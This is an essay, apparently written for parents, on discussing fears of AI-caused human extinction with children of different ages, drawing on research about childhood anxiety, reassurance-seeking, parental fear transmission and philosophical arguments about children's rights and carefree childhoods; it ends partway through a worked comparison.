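The child may well ask, "Do you promise?" A mother who isn't worried can reply, "Nobody can promise about the future, but this isn't something I worry about." A mother who is worried can say, "I can't promise that, because I don't know. I can promise to tell you the truth when you ask me." This second reply is less comforting, so she should stay with him for a while afterward.

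The eight-year-old may also ask how AI would kill everyone. Either mother can say, "People have different ideas, and none of them has happened. What were you picturing?" A step-by-step account could make the danger seem more likely to him, and he may be picturing something she can truthfully rule out, such as the classroom tablets attacking people.

#### Twelve

A twelve-year-old has often heard more than her parents realize. In surveys that Becker-Blease reviews, children aged 10 to 13 were the most distressed by frightening news, and those who reported seeing no coverage were as distressed as those who had seen a lot. This may be because adults underestimate how much children this age learn from friends and overheard conversations.

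A parent who thinks the danger is small could say, "Some serious people believe it could happen, including some who build AI. I think they're probably wrong, and I can tell you why. What did you read?" A parent who thinks it is large could say, "Some people who build AI think it could happen, and I'm afraid they may be right. Other people who understand it well think that's nonsense. I'm not certain either way."

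She is likely to ask, "What chance do you think there is?" The first father might reply, "Very small, I think, but that's a guess, because nobody can measure it." The second could say, "Maybe one in ten. That's a guess too, and a sensible person could say one in a thousand." A father could reasonably refuse to give her a number, since she may remember it and forget that it was a guess. But if he dodges a direct question, she may imagine something worse than one in ten. If he can't bring himself to give a figure, he could say, "High enough that I want them to be much more careful."

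Parents who think catastrophe is more likely than not can't truthfully tell a 12-year-old that things will probably be fine, but they can tell her that they are more worried than most people and could easily be wrong. The ParentMap psychologist's phrase "I know you can handle hard thoughts" is also useful to them, because they can believe it about their child whatever they think the odds of catastrophe are.

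#### Sixteen

A sixteen-year-old can follow the arguments and may know them better than his parents do, so he needs a discussion more than an answer. A mother who thinks the danger is small might say, "I don't expect it to, mostly because I doubt AI will get that powerful that fast. Which argument do you find convincing?" A mother who thinks the danger is large might say, "I think it could, and it bothers me. I've changed my mind about it before and I might again. What do you think?"

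When a child asks how likely a parent thinks it is that AI will kill everyone, the parent can answer and then ask for the child's own estimate. If the child says fifty percent, the parent should ask whether the child really thinks the chances are even or just has no idea.

He may then ask why he should bother with exams. The unworried mother can reply, "Because you'll almost certainly need them." The worried one might say, "Because there's a good chance you'll be around for a long time, and I don't want you to get to thirty with nothing to show for school." She could tell him about the RAND planners who hadn't saved for retirement. If he wants to do something about AI, he is old enough to read both sides, write to a politician or study the subject at university, but he should be free not to.

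Parents who disagree about the danger don't have to hide that from an older child, though a four-year-old doesn't need to know. Saying "Your dad thinks it's more dangerous than I do" is truthful, and it shows a twelve- or sixteen-year-old that two people can disagree about this and still get along.

### When the same question keeps coming back

Suppose the 8-year-old asks again every night that week. He may still be curious, but he may also have started seeking reassurance, asking the same worried question repeatedly for relief that soon fades. Some children aren't satisfied by information or a simple answer and want "unending examples, promises, and guarantees," according to Anxiety Canada's *Fact Finder*. The organization compared reassuring such a child to pouring water through a net.

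A parent can usually tell curiosity from reassurance-seeking by what the child does with the answer. A curious child hears that scientists disagree and asks why, or loses interest. A child who is seeking reassurance asks "But are you sure?", feels better briefly and then asks again, perhaps in different words or to a grandparent. Parents can also ask the child what they said last time. If he can repeat it perfectly, he isn't asking because he lacks information. A few repetitions don't mean much, since small children repeat all sorts of questions and a new headline can bring back an old one. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Anxiety in children and youth* lists repeated worried questions, reassurance-seeking and "what if" statements among the core signs of an anxiety disorder, along with being constantly on edge and avoiding things.

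Repeated reassurance is a form of accommodation, the term psychologists use for changes parents make to spare a child anxiety. It calms the child for a few minutes but keeps the worry going. The child learns that a parent's words make the fear go away, so he asks for them again next time and never finds out that the fear would have faded without them. AI makes this worse because no answer can settle the matter. A parent can't check that superintelligence will be safe the way she can check that the back door is locked.

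The evidence that accommodation feeds anxiety is fairly good, although it isn't about AI. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* (Aaron, Conran and Kiel, 2026) followed 138 American children from age 4 to 5. Mothers who accommodated more when their children were 4 reported more anxiety in them a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how anxious the children already were. The link held for children of every temperament but was strongest for those who were very shy in fairly unthreatening situations, such as when a stranger asked them a few questions.

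The same mothers described their own behavior and their children's anxiety, and a nervous mother might overstate both. Aaron and colleagues also point out that children's anxiety may itself prompt parents to accommodate it. Most of the families were white and middle class. The questionnaire combined reassurance with other kinds of accommodation, such as changing the family's routine.

Anxiety Canada said parents can stop giving reassurance all at once if the habit is new. If it is well established, they can agree to one reassurance a day, then stop after a few days. In either case, they should explain the plan while the child is calm and tell him they are confident he can manage. He will probably be more anxious and angrier at first, and parents should give him plenty of attention in other ways. They should stick to the plan, because giving in even once teaches him that persistence works.

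This advice is for a child who has already had a proper answer. The first time a girl asks whether AI will kill everyone, "I'm not going to answer that" would be unkind and would probably frighten her. By the twentieth time, her mother might say something like, "You know what I think about that one. I can see the worry is back, and it's horrible, but I know you can get through it." Anxiety Canada's final stage goes further and has parents deliberately introduce doubt by saying that the feared thing may or may not happen. That may help a child who is afraid of doorknobs, but a parent who wants to try it with human extinction should talk to a therapist first.

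Everyone the child might ask, including grandparents and teachers, has to follow the same plan. The plan also has to cover chatbots, because a girl whose parents have stopped reassuring her can ask one over and over, at any hour, whether AI will kill everyone. It should therefore include where her phone is kept overnight.

### Treating a child's anxiety through the parents

Psychologists at Yale developed a treatment called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, or SPACE, that focuses on reducing accommodation. The therapist meets only with the parents. They learn to identify what they do to spare the child anxiety, plan which of those things to stop, and respond to the child with both acceptance and confidence. SPACE is the source of the ParentMap psychologist's advice to tell a child that a thought is scary and that she can handle it.

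Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared SPACE with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, in which a therapist teaches the child ways to cope with worry. They randomly assigned 64 children to SPACE and 60 to CBT, all aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. Each treatment consisted of 12 weekly one-hour sessions, according to NIH's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019). Children in the SPACE group never saw the therapist.

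SPACE did about as well as CBT. It met the trial's test for "noninferiority," meaning it was not worse than CBT by more than a margin the researchers had set beforehand. Newswise's *New Treatment for Childhood Anxiety Works by Changing Parent Behavior* (2020) reports that about 60% of children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder afterward, according to assessors who didn't know which treatment each child had received. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

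About a fifth of the families didn't complete all the sessions and assessments. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many children would have recovered without help. There is less evidence for parents of teenagers. Yale University's *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety*, a trial of SPACE for 108 participants aged 14 to 17, was still recruiting in November 2025.

These children had diagnosed disorders, and most of their parents presumably didn't share their fears. A mother who is afraid of AI herself can't be sure that her son's fear is unfounded, as she could if he were afraid of sleeping alone, and nobody has tested SPACE with families like hers. But it should suit her better than most approaches, because it doesn't require her to say that the danger is small. She only has to believe that her son can live with not knowing, as millions of children did during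 the Cold War.

### When a child needs more help

Most children who ask about AI won't need treatment. Children's Mercy's *Talking to Kids About Tragedies* (2019) tells parents to look for changes from what is normal for their own child, including:

- trouble falling asleep or waking up, or nightmares
- headaches, stomachaches or tiredness with no clear cause
- eating more or less than usual
- clinging to parents or acting younger
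- sadness or fear that doesn't go away
- in teenagers, new or heavier use of alcohol or drugs

Any of these can have other causes, and a child may be losing sleep over a friendship when her parents think the cause is AI. A bad night after a frightening video is normal. The American Psychological Association's *How to talk to children about difficult news* (2015) recommends considering professional help if the signs persist, though it doesn't say for how many days, or if the parents feel stuck or overwhelmed. Acting sooner seems sensible if the child has stopped going to school, seeing friends or doing things she used to enjoy.

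A pediatrician or school counselor is a good person to ask first. There are effective treatments besides SPACE. Contemporary Pediatrics' *CBT and fluoxetine show comparable improvement for pediatric anxiety* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which children improved substantially with either CBT or fluoxetine (Prozac). Starting with CBT and adding medication later had advantages on several measures.

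A therapist's job is to help the child sleep, study and see her friends while experts continue to disagree about AI. Some parents may worry that a therapist will dismiss the danger or know nothing about it, but this matters less than it seems. A teenager who says there is no point in living needs help the same day, even if the reason he gives is AI and his parents partly agree with him about the danger.

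## How does a parent's own fear affect a child?

Many parents trying to calm a child about AI are frightened themselves. In Jonathan Comer's trial with terrorism news, children saw less threat when their mothers had learned, among other things, to monitor their own anxiety. Psychologists call the passing of fear from parent to child "fear transmission." It can happen through what the parent says, what the child sees the parent do, and the temperament the child inherits.

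Researchers have studied these routes using unfamiliar animals, spelling tests, twins and the Covid-19 pandemic. None seems to have studied parents who are afraid of AI, so the evidence here comes from research on other fears.

### What the parent says

Muris, van Zwol and colleagues (2010), in *Mom told me scary things about this animal*, gave 88 parents of children aged 8 to 13 threatening, pleasant or ambiguous information about an unknown animal. The parents then told their children how several unfinished stories about meeting the animal would continue. Parents who had read threatening information told scarier stories than those who had read pleasant information, and their children came to believe the animal was more frightening.

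The ambiguous version is the most relevant to AI, because experts disagree about the danger and news about it is ambiguous in much the same way. Parents who were anxious by nature turned the ambiguous version into a more threatening story than calmer parents did, and their children ended up more afraid. An anxious father who thinks he is only repeating what scientists say may be giving his daughter a darker version than he read. He could check by asking whether a scientist who disagrees with him would recognize her view in what he said.

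The children in this experiment knew nothing about the animal except what their parents told them. A 4-year-old is in a similar position with AI, but a 12-year-old can also learn about it from friends, teachers and a phone.

Children don't always say when they are afraid. In *Watch Out for the Gerbils, My Child!*, Remmerswaal, Muris and Huijding (2013) repeated an earlier experiment, this time with mothers and real animals. Children whose mothers had received negative information about the animals were more reluctant to approach them, but the information had no clear effect on how afraid the children said they were. A child who says AI doesn't bother her may still have started avoiding the computer at school.

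Covid-19 was a real danger, which makes it a closer comparison. *Covid‐19 is dangerous* found that parents who were more afraid of the virus made more negative comments about it, and that children who heard more of these comments were more afraid. The comments accounted for part of the link between the parents' fear and the children's. But frightened children may also have asked more questions and so heard more about the virus, and some of the negative comments were presumably good advice.

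*From words to worries*, a 2026 study of parents and young children talking about animals, is more reassuring. Parents who used more negative language had children who did the same, but parents' and children's fears were clearly connected only for lizards, not for snakes, spiders or turtles. Young children may repeat a parent's alarming words without sharing the parent's fear.

*The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition* (Nimphy, Mitrou et al., 2024) reviews this research. Most of the studies covered mothers in Western countries, according to *Scary huh the power of parental fear talk* (Papma, 2024). Psychologists know more about how parents frighten children than about how they encourage them, and Cosima Nimphy told Papma that researchers still need to ask children which of their parents' statements made them brave.

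### What the child sees

In *The Effect of Parental Modeling of Anxious Behaviors and Cognitions* (2010), Burstein and Ginsburg trained 25 parents to act either anxious or relaxed in front of their children, aged 8 to 12, before a spelling test. Each child saw both behaviors. When the parent acted anxious, children felt more anxious, had more worried thoughts and had a stronger desire to avoid the test, though they spelled just as well. According to a later review, *Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases*, the effect was stronger with fathers.

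Because the parents were acting, genes can't explain the difference between the two versions. But this was a small pilot study, and the parents voiced anxious thoughts as well as acting nervous, so it can't separate the effect of what children saw from the effect of what they heard. A spelling test also takes only minutes, while a parent who is afraid of AI may be tense for months, and the child may notice him reading his phone through dinner or going quiet when someone mentions college.

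Pavlova, Bagnell and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-Specific Transmission of Anxiety Disorders From Parents to Offspring*, looked for signs of learning by example among 398 young Canadians. Participants were more likely to have an anxiety disorder if their same-sex parent had one than if their opposite-sex parent did. Sons and daughters inherit about equally from both parents, so this suggests that children copy the parent they identify with. The finding doesn't prove that they do, because the researchers observed the families only once.

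### What the child inherits

Anxious parents could also have anxious children because they share genes. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* (Eley et al., 2015) is a study of Swedish twins and their children, designed to separate genes from upbringing. A girl whose mother is an identical twin shares as many genes with her aunt as with her mother, but grows up with her mother. If her anxiety resembles her mother's more than her aunt's, genes alone can't be the reason.

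A second comparison uses families of fraternal twins, in which a child shares only about a quarter of her genes with her parent's twin. If genes pass anxiety on, children should resemble a parent's identical twin in anxiety more than they would a fraternal twin.

The study included 385 pairs of identical twins and 486 pairs of fraternal twins. Their children were nearly 16 on average. The table shows how closely the children's anxiety matched each adult's.

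| Child compared with | Share of genes in common | Correlation in anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Own parent | Half | .20 |
| Parent's identical twin | Half | .11 |
| Parent's fraternal twin | About a quarter | .02 |

Eley and colleagues concluded that anxiety passed between parents and children mainly through their life together, and found no significant genetic transmission. The difference between .11 and .02 may mean that genes play some part, and the researchers say a larger sample might have confirmed this. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* notes that other twin studies attribute about 40% of the differences between people in anxiety to genes. One possible explanation is that different genes influence anxiety at 15 and at 45.

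Later studies mostly find that genes are not the whole explanation. *Intergenerational transmission of parental neuroticism to emotional problems in 8‐year‐old children* (Ask, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2021) used data on more than 11,000 extended Norwegian families and found that genes explained almost none of the link between a mother's tendency to worry and her child's anxiety. However, the mothers rated both themselves and their children, and a worried mother may see more worry in her child.

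Inherited temperament may affect how strongly a child reacts to a parent's fear. Aktar and Perez Edgar write that children who are fearful by temperament have a higher risk of anxiety, and that what parents say and show can raise or lower that risk. A parent with one bold child and one timid child may therefore need to be more careful around the timid one.

Living with an anxious parent has a small effect on children, on average. Ahmadzadeh, Schoeler and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research*, combined six publications covering more than 12,700 families. After allowing for genes, they found a correlation of .13 between parents' anxiety and children's emotional problems, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in those problems. Part of that correlation probably reflects children's anxiety affecting their parents. In *Anxiety in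 the family*, a study of adopted children, a child's anxiety at age 7 predicted the adoptive mother's anxiety a year later.

These family studies also measured a lasting tendency to worry. A mother who had been calm all her life until she read Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 would have scored as calm. For her, the experiments on words and behavior are a better guide, and she can change how she speaks and acts.

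### Does hiding the fear work?

*Keep It to Yourself?* (Waters, Karnilowicz and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when parents hide their feelings from their children. The study included 107 parents, almost half of them fathers, and their children aged 7 to 11.

The researchers first put each parent under stress. While the child waited in another room, the parent gave a five-minute speech and then answered questions from two evaluators, who frowned and shook their heads. The researchers randomly assigned parents either to hide every emotion from their child or to act naturally. Each parent and child then spent six minutes discussing something they often argued about, while sensors tracked the stress response in each person's heart.

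When a mother was hiding her feelings, changes in her stress predicted changes in her child's about half a minute later. This didn't happen when mothers acted naturally. Fathers' stress didn't pass to their children in either group, but fathers who were hiding their feelings picked up stress from their children, which the researchers hadn't expected. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated pairs in the hiding group much less warm, at 2.0 on a five-point scale versus 3.1 for the others. Children in that group were also less warm, though nobody had told them to hide anything.

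The coldness may be partly due to the instructions. Parents had to hide every emotion, including affection, which is much more than a worried father hides when he smiles through dinner. The stress also came from a speech, not a danger to the child, and the link between mothers and children disappeared when the pairs moved on to building with blocks and playing. So the experiment can't show that a mother who hides her fear of AI will make her child afraid of AI, but it suggests that the child may feel the strain without knowing the cause.

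*Not in Front of the Kids* (Karnilowicz, Waters and Mendes, 2019) analyzed the block-building task with the same group of families. Children of mothers who hid their feelings seemed less warm, though observers saw no loss of warmth in the mothers. "Kids pick up on suppression," Sara Waters said in Washington State University's *Emotional suppression has negative outcomes on children* (2018).

Showing every fear doesn't look like a good alternative. In *The role of parental fearfulness and modeling in children's fear*, children were more fearful the more often their mothers reported expressing fears to them. Having a timid child may lead a mother to talk about fear more, but the result fits the experiments with animals and spelling tests.

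A parent can also take a middle course and wait until the worst of the fear has passed before talking to the child. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* defines suppression as hiding the outward signs of an emotion without changing the emotion itself, and a parent who waits has less to hide. Waters and colleagues didn't test this approach, but it avoids the problem they found.

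### Sharing a feeling without leaning on the child

A parent can show a child both a feeling and how she deals with it. A mother might tell her 8-year-old son, "I read something that worried me, so I'm a bit quiet. I'm going for a walk, and then I'll make dinner." He learns why she seems different and that people can be worried and still do everyday things, and he doesn't have to do anything about her worry.

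If a mother tells her son that she can't sleep because of AI, that she doesn't know how she'll bear it and that nobody else understands, she makes him her confidant. Even if all of this is true, he now has to look after her. He may hide his own fears to avoid adding to hers, or start checking whether she is all right. Parents can usually tell whether they have relied on a child in this way by considering who comforted whom. Even a 16-year-old, who may be flattered that his father confides in him about the end of the world and able to discuss it intelligently, shouldn't be his father's main source of support.

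Even very young children notice their parents' moods. One parent in *Perceptions of Stress, Well-Being, and Intervention Preferences Among Parents* described a 3-year-old who asks whether the parent is mad, happy or frustrated. The parent had been teaching the child words for feelings and thought this helped her. A child that age needs only a short answer, such as "I'm a bit worried about a grown-up thing, and I'm taking care of it."

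Talking about bad feelings in more detail may not help small children. *Associations Between Fathers' and Mothers' Psychopathology Symptoms, Parental Emotion Socialization* found that 3-year-olds whose mothers discussed negative emotions with them in more detail had more emotional problems a year later. Those children may already have had more negative emotions to discuss, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that explaining a parent's fear more thoroughly will make it easier for a child to live with.

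### What a frightened parent can do first

Frightened parents need to calm down before talking to their children. In *Mindful parenting*, a study of Indian mothers during the pandemic, a mother named Aanya described counting backwards or asking her husband to look after their 5-year-old while she calmed down. A parent who has just read an alarming post about AI can do the same. Molly Kinder read the warnings after the school drop-off, so she had some hours before pickup, but a parent who reads them just before pickup doesn't have that time.

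If a child asks about AI while her father is upset, he can almost always wait to answer. He can say, "That's a good question and I want to answer it properly. Let's talk after dinner." He then has to follow through, or he will seem to be avoiding the question. Early evening or a car ride is usually better than bedtime, when she would be left alone in the dark thinking about what he said.

Parents can cut down on news for their own sake as well as the child's. A parent who reads about AI for twenty minutes after the children are asleep will miss very little that matters compared with one who checks all day. Turning off alerts helps, because a headline about extinction can appear while a 7-year-old is looking at photographs on the phone.

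Children also overhear a lot, from the back seat, through a bedroom wall or on a speakerphone. Parents who need to talk about AI with each other should do it when the children are out or asleep. If a child walks in anyway, going silent will probably worry her more than a plain explanation such as "We were talking about some news about computers. Did you want something?"

The parent still needs an adult to talk to. A partner or friend is the obvious choice, although a friend who is equally frightened may make things worse. Some of the mothers in CNN's report turned to online forums. These can relieve loneliness, but their members keep posting alarming stories, so a parent should notice whether she feels better or worse after an hour there.

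Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of the workday, including with clients who don't work in tech. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Thompson as having "never seen an existential threat like this" in that career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread." These are individual therapists' impressions, and clients in Silicon Valley are probably more exposed to the subject than most people.

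KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), on the Seattle television station's website, reported that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. The figure comes from a survey by Thriveworks, a therapy provider that benefits if people think this anxiety needs treatment. Its therapists' suggestions include writing in a journal and challenging negative thoughts, which are harmless and free. Neither report shows how many of these anxious adults are parents, or how many fear extinction rather than losing a job.

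A parent who has been unable for weeks to sleep, work or enjoy their children should see a doctor or therapist, whether or not the fear of AI is justified. Treating the parent may also be the quickest way to help the child. SPACE, a treatment for childhood anxiety, involves sessions only with the parents.

### When a child overhears "There may be no future"

Suppose a mother tells her sister on the phone at ten at night, "I don't know why we're saving for college. There may be no future." Then she sees her 9-year-old son on the stairs.

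She can end the call and take a few breaths before going to him. Then she should ask what he heard, because he may not know she was talking about AI. To a 9-year-old, "no future" and "saving for college" could mean that the family has run out of money or that his mother is ill.

Once she knows, she can briefly tell him the truth. "I was talking about AI. Some people think it could become very dangerous one day, and I'd been reading about it and got scared. I don't know what will happen, and nobody else does either. I'm sorry you heard it like that." She can add that she exaggerated, but only if she did.

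She shouldn't tell him she was talking about a film. He heard the part about college, so he would probably see through it, and he would have to cope alone with what he heard.

Next she can tell him how she copes: "When I get scared I talk to Aunt Rosa, and it helps. You don't have to make me feel better." If they are still saving for college, she can tell him that too. It may reassure him more than anything else she says, because it shows him his parents are still planning for him to grow up. Then she takes him back to bed and stays for a few minutes.

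A 4-year-old who overhears an upset mother would notice her voice more than her words, and would only need to hear, "I was upset, and I'm feeling better now. Let's get you tucked in." A 15-year-old will want to know whether his mother meant what she said. She should tell him, preferably the next day after she has slept, and ask what he thinks.

Some conversations go worse than this. The mother might burst into tears, talk for an hour or snap, "It's nothing, go to bed." She can still put it right the next day by saying, "Last night I told you it was nothing. That wasn't true, and I'm sorry. I was worried about something in the news. Do you want to ask me about it?" One apology is enough, because if she keeps apologizing, he will have to keep reassuring her.

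Nobody seems to have studied how parents repair a conversation like this, so the example is based only on general advice about honesty and calm. Waters worried that her research would give parents another reason to feel guilty. "It's not that you are screwing up," she told parents in Washington State University's *Everything is not fine*, adding that children are good at working through feelings.

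### Is it dishonest to stay calm?

A parent who believes that AI may well kill her children could object that staying calm in front of them is a kind of lie. If the house were on fire, she wouldn't mention it in a pleasant voice and then change the subject. Her fear fits what she believes, she might say, and hiding it gives her children a false picture of the world.

This objection is partly right, because people can mislead each other without saying anything false. If a mother is worried about AI but shrugs and goes on chopping onions when her 12-year-old daughter asks whether it worries her, she deceives the girl, who will conclude that it doesn't.

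A parent can stay calm and still admit her fear, saying in an ordinary voice, "Yes, it frightens me, and I think it's one of the most serious problems there is." A patient will understand the danger of an operation better if the surgeon explains it calmly. A child who sees her mother panic is likely to remember the panic and miss the explanation.

Nimphy and colleagues point out that fear transmission helps children recognize danger and get away from it. If a mother screams when her son is about to step on a snake, he can jump back. But an 8-year-old can't escape superintelligence the way he could escape a fire, so the same alarm would keep him awake without making him any safer.

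A teenager, though, can act on a warning. If his parents seem calm but have stopped saving for college because they don't expect him to need it, they are hiding a decision that affects his plans. They should tell him while he can still argue against it.

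## Should a parent raise the subject before the child does?

Most advice about frightening subjects is for parents whose child has already asked a question or seen the news. Raising the subject unprompted is harder to justify, and parents in AI safety who have written about the question mostly avoid doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks parents should neither bring up the danger nor lie about it, and Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, describes telling her children "not a lot."

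No study settles this question, so the choice depends mostly on arguments, many from philosophers writing about school, religion or play. Together, these arguments favor waiting with a small child and raising the subject first with a teenager. Between about 8 and 12, a lot depends on what the child has already heard, which parents can find out by asking.

### Reasons to speak first

The most practical argument for speaking first is that the child will hear about AI catastrophe anyway, and it's better that she hear about it from someone who loves her. In Michigan Public's *How to talk to your teen about AI* (2025), Marc Watkins makes a similar argument about chatbots and advises parents to bring up AI before children meet it through friends. Bernard and McNall apply this reasoning to the extinction warnings. They write that a 10-year-old can't tell "AI industry disagreement" from "The world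 is ending." A parent who has already raised the subject can explain the difference.

Children's chances of hearing about AI catastrophe vary widely. Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread on X, which few 7-year-olds use. Some children who do hear about it will shrug it off. A 6-year-old can easily ignore a classmate who says robots will kill everyone if he often makes things up. A parent will probably break the news more gently than a classmate would, but the child will also be more likely to believe it.

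Silence can also teach a child that a subject is forbidden. Many Swedish teenagers in the 1980s took adults' silence about nuclear war to mean that adults hardly cared about it. Bernard and McNall warn that when an adult brushes off a child's worry, the child learns not to bring that adult the next one. But they are describing a child who has already spoken up. A girl who has never heard of AI extinction can't notice that her parents aren't discussing it, but she will notice if her father turns off the radio whenever the news mentions AI. Parents can also show that hard questions are welcome by answering the ones she already has, about sex, money or why Grandpa is in the hospital.

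Older children may be entitled to know about anything that could shape their lives. This argument is hard to rebut when the child is 16 and choosing what to study. He can read about AI on his own, but he may not realize that his parents take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and their opinion may matter to him more than a stranger's.

### What children have a right to know

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives this claim some legal support. Most countries have ratified the treaty, though the United States has not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*. Under Article 12, children who can form their own views may express them "in all matters affecting the child," and those views should carry more weight as the child matures. Article 13 protects a child's freedom to seek and receive information. Under Article 17,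 governments should encourage the media to produce material that benefits children and encourage guidelines to protect them from harmful material.

None of this obliges a parent to explain superintelligence to a child. The duties fall on governments, and a freedom to seek information mainly protects a child who looks for it. A 12-year-old who wants a library book about AI risk has a good claim under Article 13, but it would be a stretch to say that a 5-year-old has a claim to information he hasn't asked for.

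The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, has published guidance on Article 12 that applies more directly to families. *The right of the child to be heard* (2009) explains that a child can't give a proper opinion without knowing the options and their consequences, and that parents are among those who should provide this information. This duty to inform arises when there is a decision to make. If parents plan to move to the countryside or stop paying into a college fund because of AI, their children should hear the reason before the plan is final. This argument for telling them mostly disappears if AI doesn't change the family's plans.

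The committee also sets no minimum age and wants governments to presume that a child can form a view. "She's too young to understand" is therefore a poor reason not to tell a 6-year-old why she is moving across the country, though the explanation can be very simple.

Philosophers who write about parents' duties often cite "the child's right to an open future," a phrase Joel Feinberg coined in 1980. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum explains that Feinberg thought adults hold some rights in trust for children until the children are old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the sidewalk, but someone who cut off her legs would already be violating her right to do so later. Similarly, parents shouldn't make a child's most important choices for her before she can make them herself.

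Feinberg's idea can support either side. A 17-year-old who knows nothing about the dispute over AI is planning his life without information that bears on it. But a girl who hears at 9 that there may be no future, and stops trying at school, could lose options she would have wanted at 20. The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* argues that talk of extinction is already scaring young people away from careers in AI, though the company behind the newsletter teaches AI courses and so has an interest in recruiting them. A child who first hears about the danger at 13 instead of 6 has probably lost no options.

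Extinction would end every child's future, so anyone who accepts Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future has a strong reason to want adults to prevent it. Adults can work to prevent it without telling a kindergartner about the risk.

Joseph Millum doubts that the right to an open future can settle any of these questions. If it requires parents to keep every option open, it is too demanding, because an hour spent on piano can't be spent on chess. If it requires only a reasonable range of options, somebody has to decide which ones matter, and Feinberg's argument provides no method for doing so. Millum adds that the example of the legs is misleading because that child loses the capacity to walk, not just access to particular walks. A child whose parents don't mention AI keeps her capacity to learn about it later.

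Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that the sound claims people base on a child's right to an open future come from the child's interests or from other, less disputed rights. Parents could apply this argument by asking what their own child would gain or lose by hearing about AI now.

### Reasons to wait

One reason not to raise AI catastrophe with a young child is that she can't do anything with the news. Many parents would tell her about her grandmother's cancer, and they'd be right to, even though she can't do anything about that either. Her parents are upset and the family spends weekends at the hospital, so she needs an explanation. Nothing in a 5-year-old's day needs explaining by AI catastrophe unless her parents are visibly frightened or the family is acting on their fear. A teenager can do several things with the news, including arguing with it, so this reason mostly applies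 to small children.

The parent may also be wrong. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. The next morning, their children saw that parents who had been completely sure were wrong. Today's estimates of AI risk are too far apart to all be right. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own estimate, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess."

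Past failed predictions of human extinction are weaker evidence against new ones than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. They do show that people can be certain about the end of the world and still be wrong. A parent can address this with a 14-year-old by sincerely saying "I could be wrong," but a 6-year-old will probably miss that caveat. A parent who dismisses the danger could also be wrong, but a 6-year-old loses very little if her father mistakenly says nothing.

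The conversation may also serve the parent more than the child. Molly Kinder told Shammas that since becoming a mother, her "number one task was to nurture these kids and keep them alive." A parent who feels that way will want to do something about a danger she can't control, and she can tell her children right away. Staying silent can be just as self-serving, since it spares her a conversation she dreads. Most parents will have mixed motives either way, and that doesn't make the conversation wrong. A mother who is unsure of her motives could talk to a friend first, then see whether she still wants to tell her son and can name one thing he would gain from it.

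### What dread could take from a childhood

Philosophers have recently asked whether childhood is valuable in itself or only as preparation for adulthood. In *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, Anca Gheaus (2015) borrows a thought experiment from Samantha Brennan in which a pill could instantly turn a newborn into an adult. Anyone who thinks it would be a mistake to use the pill probably believes that childhood is good for something besides producing adults. Gheaus believes this, and gives play as an example of something good for a child apart from what it teaches her.

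If Gheaus is right, making a child more resilient at 30 isn't enough to justify two years of dread in childhood. The argument should matter most to parents who are very worried about AI. A father who thinks his daughter may never grow up has less reason than other parents to spend her childhood preparing her for adulthood, and more reason to make sure she enjoys it.

In *Carefreeness and Children's Well-Being*, the philosopher Luara Ferracioli makes a stronger claim, that a child can't have a good childhood without being carefree. By this she means being disposed to live largely without worry and responsibility, though with some bad moments. She is writing about children from roughly 3 to 12, and her argument has three steps:

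1. Friendship, play and schooling make a childhood good only if the child embraces them as her own.
2. An adult can embrace something stressful because she has good reasons for it, as an aid worker in South Sudan might. A child's judgment isn't mature enough for that, so she has to enjoy the thing.
3. A child who is worried or stressed most of the time can't enjoy things enough.

The third step depends on psychological research suggesting that good and bad feelings tend to crowd each other out. That seems true on average, but many anxious children still get great pleasure from things like soccer. The second step is also doubtful. Gheaus cites developmental psychologists who think adults have long underestimated how well young children reason, and a thoughtful 11-year-old may have good reasons for doing something hard. Ferracioli probably shows that constant worry seriously damages a childhood,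 which is a weaker conclusion than hers but enough for parents deciding whether to raise the subject of AI.

One frightening conversation wouldn't take away a child's carefreeness in Ferracioli's sense, but months of lying awake would. She also thinks that a child who never faces hardship becomes a vulnerable adult. Brennan calls it a "tough question" how much failure and other bad experience children need to become resilient. Neither philosopher supports hiding every hard truth. But children already face hardships they can usually recover from, such as losing a friend or a pet, and these are better practice for a 7-year-old than a danger that may last for decades.

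The preamble to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child says that a child should grow up in "happiness, love and understanding" and that adults should fully prepare her for an independent life. A parent of a 5-year-old can concentrate on the first aim, but by 16 the second matters much more.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a mother is deciding whether to tell her 9-year-old son about the risk of human extinction from AI or wait. Let *p* be the chance that he soon hears about it from someone else, *H* the distress he would feel if he did, and *T* the distress he would feel on hearing it from her. Telling him causes *T* for certain, but if she waits, he may not hear about it at all, so the expected distress is *p* × *H*. Telling him first causes less expected distress when *p* × *H* is greater than *T*.

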